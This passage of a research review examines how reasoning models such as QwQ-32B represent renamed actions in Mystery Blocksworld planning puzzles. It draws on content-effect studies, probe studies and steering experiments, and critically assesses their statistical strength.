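Reasoning models usually have the rules in the prompt, whereas Gemma and the taxi models had to infer them from examples. But a model may fail to use rules it has been given. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that a model can form a representation from its prompt and still be unable to use it for later predictions.

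Reasoning models can also write out the state and consider several actions before choosing one. A ranking test applied before they reason would miss this. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the legal moves for 35 games, and most of its lists were complete and correct. These lists are much better evidence of rule knowledge than a valid plan, because they include many moves that would be useless for winning.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce planning that carries over to new domains. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, training rewarded a small model for valid plans and penalized it for broken preconditions, but the model solved no tasks in new domains. Huang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2-7B's success in new domains from 0% to 12.5%, but without it, the model had already reached 12.2% when given three attempts at each task. The training may have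 made the model more likely to produce plans it could already find occasionally, rather than giving it a new ability to plan.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies similar methods to a larger reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. It uses probes to read a map of a grid world from the model's activations, then checks whether the model's moves make sense on that map. This check matters because an agent can choose sensible moves and still miss the goal if its map is wrong.

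A good test for renamed planning tasks would give an open-weight reasoning model the rules of an unfamiliar domain, let it reason, and then ask whether each possible next action is legal, including legal actions that lead away from the goal. A model that planned well but misjudged these actions would resemble the Gemma versions trained on optimal plans. If the model judged them correctly under many sets of names, partial knowledge of the rules would be a much less likely explanation for its success.

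## How one reasoning model represents renamed actions

QwQ-32B's weights are public, so researchers can record its activations while it reasons about a renamed task. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Dmitrii Kharlapenko and colleagues tracked how QwQ's activations for words such as "attack" changed over thousands of tokens of reasoning. They then altered the activations to test whether this changed how many tasks QwQ solved. The probe study of Gemma did not include a causal test like this.

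QwQ solved 96% of 300 four-block puzzles with the ordinary action names. When the actions had names like "attack" and "feast", it solved 35%, or 33% in the paper's breakdown by vocabulary. The drop was larger for GPT-4.1, from 92% to 18%, and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model the same size as QwQ, from 81% to 8%.

### Which words did most harm

QwQ's score depended heavily on the choice of new words. The table shows eleven of the twenty vocabularies.

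| Theme | Pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| Opening and closing | open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| Reversed meanings | release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| Farming and crafts | harvest, ignite, carve, suspend | 11% |
| Law | prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| Cooking | chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
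| Nonsense words | flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| Original Mystery Blocksworld | attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| Mystical terms | illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| Dark mystical terms | whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| Random strings | tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |

The random strings are a special case, because QwQ recognised the task as Blocksworld. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute the rest of the spread to interference from the words' usual meanings. They think this interference is strongest when the words form a coherent story, as in gardening, or suggest operations that undo each other, as "open" and "close" do.

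If that is right, a low score may mean that QwQ can't ignore the words, even though it could use the structure of the task. The spread in scores supports this, because the rules and puzzles are the same in every row. QwQ solved nearly half of the puzzles with mystical words, so a general inability to handle unfamiliar names can't explain its 5% with gardening words.

The researchers tested the idea by adding five vocabularies, with mixed results. "Open" and "close" scored very badly, as the researchers expected, and so did the reversed meanings. But cooking words scored 27%, slightly above the middle of the range, even though they form as coherent a story as gardening words. Nonsense words scored much lower than either mystical vocabulary, although they have no usual meaning to interfere.

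Some words in the best of the real-word vocabularies may have helped because they hint at the right idea: "unburdened" stands for clear, "shrouds" for on, "hollow" for an empty hand and "unmask" for unstacking. In the vocabulary that uses "open" and "close", the predicates may have caused more trouble than those two words, since picking up and putting down undo each other, as opening and closing do. That vocabulary uses "matches" for "on", but matching works in both directions, and two blocks can't each be on top of the other.

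The limit of 24,576 tokens per attempt may also have lowered some scores, since successful solutions typically needed 15,000 to 20,000. Reporting how many attempts hit the limit under each vocabulary would show how much this matters.

### Content effects in people and models

The way a puzzle is presented also affects how easily people solve it. In the 1980s, psychologists gave volunteers several versions of the Tower of Hanoi, including stories about monsters holding globes. The versions had the same structure, but the hardest took sixteen times as long to solve as the easiest, the original with pegs and discs.

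Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect. For example, the argument "all dogs are animals and some animals are pets, so some dogs are pets" is invalid, because the pets might all be other animals. But people accept arguments like this far more readily than ones of the same form with an absurd conclusion, such as "some dogs are cats".

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found the same bias in people and in models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. On an easier task, which only required turning "X is bigger than Y" around, both were highly accurate and content did not detectably affect their accuracy. A model might likewise apply one renamed rule correctly but still do worse on a full planning task because of the names.

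Some newer models show almost none of this bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 100% of arguments correctly when logic agreed with intuition and 98.6% when the two conflicted. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a reasoning model, scored 86.3% and 58.3%, so learning to reason at length doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably help either. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the steps often justified the same biased answer.

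This may be because models don't keep logic and knowledge separate. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues, who found that models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but that these are entangled with knowledge about the world.

Arguments about dogs and cats test whether a model can ignore what it believes, whereas renamed planning tasks test whether it can accept a new meaning for a word. Two other experiments come closer to testing the latter. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) replaced digits and arithmetic signs with other symbols and asked models to do addition. In one prompt, the symbols for "34825 + 6071 =" spelled out a question about the capital of France.

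DeepSeek-R1 gave the right sum 96% of the time when the symbols were meaningless letters and 90% when they were random words. Its accuracy fell to 82% when the words formed a statement and to 40% when they formed a question with a one-word answer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 never fell below 94%. R1's results fit the idea that words reduce accuracy more when they make sense together, though a question could also lead the model to answer it instead of doing the sum. The figures need checking because the paper gives GPT-4o exactly the same accuracy as R1 at four of the five levels of difficulty.

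*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measured interference from a word's usual meaning, which may not cause a wrong answer. A typical prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The test compares the probabilities of "forest" and "hospital", then repeats the comparison with a neutral word in place of "doctor". In one example, Gemma 2 2B gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", so it would almost always answer correctly. With neutral words, the ratio was about 17 million.

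All eleven models that Wang tested showed interference on average, and stronger usual associations generally produced more of it. None was a reasoning model, and the largest had nine billion parameters. In a long plan, even a slight bias towards the old meaning could cause an error.

Opposites interfered least in Wang's test, but vocabularies with reversed meanings were among QwQ's worst. Reversed meanings may be especially likely to cause errors in Blocksworld. If QwQ stops treating "release" as picking up, the word's usual meaning suggests putting down, which is another action in the same domain. When "illuminate" is the word for picking up, its usual meaning doesn't suggest any of the four actions.

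### Separating an action's role from its name

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared QwQ's activations across vocabularies to find out what the model represents apart from the words themselves. At each layer, a token's activations form a vector, or list of numbers. The vector for "attack" depends on the text before it, so it can change as the model reasons.

The researchers first collected the vectors for an action's name, and for the token just before it, from a short stretch of text in many reasoning traces. They averaged these to get one vector *r*(*a*, *N*) for action *a* in vocabulary *N*. This vector still contains whatever the four action names in that vocabulary have in common, such as a connection with gardening. To remove it, they subtracted the average over the four actions:

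*v*(*a*, *N*) = *r*(*a*, *N*) − ¼ Σ *r*(*b*, *N*), summed over all four actions *b*.

They then averaged *v*(*a*, *N*) across vocabularies to get a single vector *u*(*a*) for each action. Averaging should largely cancel out what is specific to names like "attack" or "prosecute" and leave what the different names for picking up have in common. They repeated this at every layer and every 200 tokens, and did the same for the predicates.

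Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors *x* and *y* point in the same direction:

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|).

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### Different names, similar vectors

As QwQ reasoned, its vectors for the same action under different names became more similar, until the similarity levelled off at around 7,000 tokens. At about that point, QwQ typically stopped examining single actions and began trying to chain them together. In deeper layers, the vectors for each action clustered together, whichever vocabulary the names came from.

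Even for the ordinary action names, QwQ's vectors had almost no similarity to the averages from the renamed tasks at the start of a trace, but grew more similar as it reasoned. "Pick up" already has the right dictionary meaning, so the averages must capture something else, such as the action's role in the puzzle.

The team also reports that the vectors for different actions grew less and less similar, and takes this as evidence that QwQ was learning to distinguish them. But the subtraction largely guarantees this result. The four vectors *v*(*a*, *N*) always sum to zero, so when one turns towards *u*(pick up), the other three must on average turn away from it. If all four are equally long and the matching action has a similarity of 0.6 to *u*(pick up), the others average −0.2.

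The growing similarity between names for the same action is not guaranteed in this way, but it may partly reflect grammar. Stacking and unstacking involve two objects, while picking up and putting down involve one, and the vectors for stacking and unstacking were closer to each other than to the other vectors. Grammar can't easily explain why the vectors also separate picking up from putting down, but these two actions come at different points in a plan, which could explain it.

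Convergence also isn't enough to make a model good at planning. Qwen2.5-32B, from which the Qwen team developed QwQ, solved none of the Mystery Blocksworld puzzles, yet its vectors converged almost as quickly as QwQ's when it read QwQ's traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved only 8% of the puzzles, but its vectors also levelled off at around 7,000 tokens.

Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that language models in general adapt their representations to the text, and that reasoning models benefit because they write enough text to do so. Ward, Lin and colleagues report another case in which a reasoning model seems to build on something already present in its base model. A direction they found in the base model's activations made the reasoning model go back and reconsider its steps, but didn't have this effect on the base model.

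### Maps that a model may not use

The method builds on an experiment by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*). They placed unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a grid and showed Llama 3.1 8B a long random walk from word to neighbouring word. After enough steps, the model's averaged vectors for the words formed a similar grid, and the model predicted next words that were neighbours of the current one.

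They also arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring. The usual order remained the most prominent pattern in the vectors, and the new order appeared as a weaker one. Given enough text, the model still followed the new order. Old and new meanings can evidently coexist in the same vectors, as the interference account of QwQ's failures requires.

A 2026 critique, ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the grid could be a by-product. Some parts of a language model mix each word's vector with that of the previous word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. The critique starts with a random vector *e* for each word and adds the average of its neighbours' vectors:

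*e*′(word) = *e*(word) + average of *e*(neighbour) over all its neighbours.

After this one step, the vectors form a recognisable grid. To predict a legal next word, the model only has to recall which words followed the current one earlier. In the critique's experiment, disabling 32 components that do this reduced accuracy from about 90% to 40%, but the grid remained. This explanation also has a gap, because the mixing happens from the first words onwards but the grid appears only much later. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome) independently reproduces the grid and tries to reconcile the two accounts.

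A model may also be unable to use such a map for anything new. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models with prompts containing a random walk through a grid of words, followed by examples of a rule such as "go to the word two places down". The models had to apply the rule to another word. Their vectors reflected the grid, but the models mostly failed, and some did far better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates.

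Lepori and colleagues also tested reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so it could follow the rule once it had them.

The same doubts apply to QwQ. Its vectors for "attack" and "prosecute" might become similar merely because the surrounding text has a similar pattern, and QwQ might not use the similarity to plan. Testing this requires changing the vectors.

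### Giving QwQ its later representations early

In the steering experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues took vectors from about 7,000 tokens into successful traces and inserted them much earlier in new ones. Wherever the name of an action or predicate appeared between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they mixed its current vector *h* with the later vector *v*:

*h*′ = ⅔*h* + ⅓*v*.

They rescaled the result to the length of *h* and let QwQ continue. For *v*, they used either the vector from the same vocabulary or the average across vocabularies, with random noise as a control. They tested each vector on 100 new puzzles in each of 14 vocabularies, excluding the random strings. The table shows the average change in the success rate, in percentage points.

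| Layer changed | Vector from the same vocabulary | Average across vocabularies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.57 | +1.79 |
| 30 | +0.64 | +1.36 |
| 40 | +0.57 | +1.43 |
| 50 | +0.36 | +0.93 |

Even random noise in the first ten layers raised the success rate. The noise may have weakened the words' usual meanings, which would support the interference account. But weakening those meanings isn't always enough to produce the correct answer. When Wang inserted activations from unrelated prompts into five small models, the familiar answer became less likely, but the correct answer's likelihood fell even more.

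At layer 20, inserting random noise lowered QwQ's success rate by 0.36 points, so the gains there seem to depend on what the inserted vectors contain. The average across vocabularies did best at every layer in the table. This suggests that the gains come from what the vocabularies share, although the average also included the vocabulary under test. Leaving that vocabulary out would test more cleanly whether the representation transfers to new names.

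The effects are small. Over 1,400 attempts, 1.79 points is about 25 more solved puzzles, and the average vector's advantage at layer 20 is about three puzzles. Both results at layer 20 and the average vector's result at layer 40 are statistically significant by the usual test, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. The paper also reports gains of up to 11 points for "attack" and "feast", but it picks the best of four layers for each vocabulary, which makes lucky results more likely.

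### Subtracting and replacing the vectors

If QwQ relies on these vectors, removing them should lower its score. The researchers subtracted each action's learned vector between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. As a control, they subtracted the same vectors after shuffling them among the actions. In the better of two versions, subtracting the correct vectors lowered the score by 2.9 points more than subtracting the shuffled ones, give or take about one point. This is further evidence that QwQ uses information specific to each action, though the effect is again modest.

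The researchers also ran a patching test, in which they replaced the vectors completely. They gave every name for picking up the same vector, built from the averages across vocabularies, and did the same for the other actions and the predicates. QwQ solved more puzzles with the correct replacements than with shuffled ones, so it could work to some extent with vectors that didn't depend on the particular names.

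However, QwQ stayed reasonably accurate even when every action received the same vector, so its accuracy with the averaged vectors is weak evidence that they contain everything it needs. The replacement affected only 2,000 tokens of a much longer trace, and QwQ could probably recover the differences between actions later from the rules in the prompt. Only the lower accuracy with shuffled vectors shows that matching the right vector to the right action matters.

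In an exploratory version of the steering experiment, the researchers shuffled the vectors so that each action got another action's vector. This hurt performance between about layers 5 and 20, as one would expect if QwQ was using the vectors to tell the actions apart. From layer 30 onwards, though, the wrong vectors helped about as much as the right ones, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

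Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the vectors for different actions share useful structural information. But the method subtracts the average over all four actions, which removes whatever they share equally, so any remaining shared information would have to be common to only some of them, such as involving two objects. Alternatively, the later layers might respond well to any vector that resembles QwQ's normal activations. The result could also be due to chance, since the shuffled test covered fewer vocabularies and layers than the main experiment.

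This weakens the evidence from layer 40, where a gain from the correct vector may have little to do with its being correct. Layer 20 provides better evidence because the correct vectors helped there and random noise did not.

### Roles, rules or a familiar puzzle

The experiments make it likely that QwQ develops a representation of each action that is partly independent of its name, and that this representation helps it a little. They don't show how much of QwQ's success depends on the representation. QwQ can also use the written rules and its own notes, and steering it towards the later vectors did not correct most of its failures.

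It is also unclear whether the vectors encode an action's preconditions and effects or only its typical place in a plan. QwQ might have partly recognised Blocksworld without mentioning it, since its vectors for the renamed actions came to resemble those for the ordinary ones.

The same study found converging vectors in models from several developers, but it tested their causal role only in QwQ on Blocksworld. The steering results still need independent replication, preferably with more puzzles, layers chosen in advance, and a randomly generated domain as well as Blocksworld.

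Changing a rule would help show what the vectors encode. If the hand could hold two blocks, for example, "attack" would no longer require harmony. Researchers could insert vectors from ordinary Mystery Blocksworld into QwQ's reasoning about this new version. If QwQ then started treating harmony as a requirement for "attack", the vectors would carry part of the old rule. If it still applied the new rule just as well, the vectors would more likely encode which action a word stands for, and QwQ would get the rule from the prompt.
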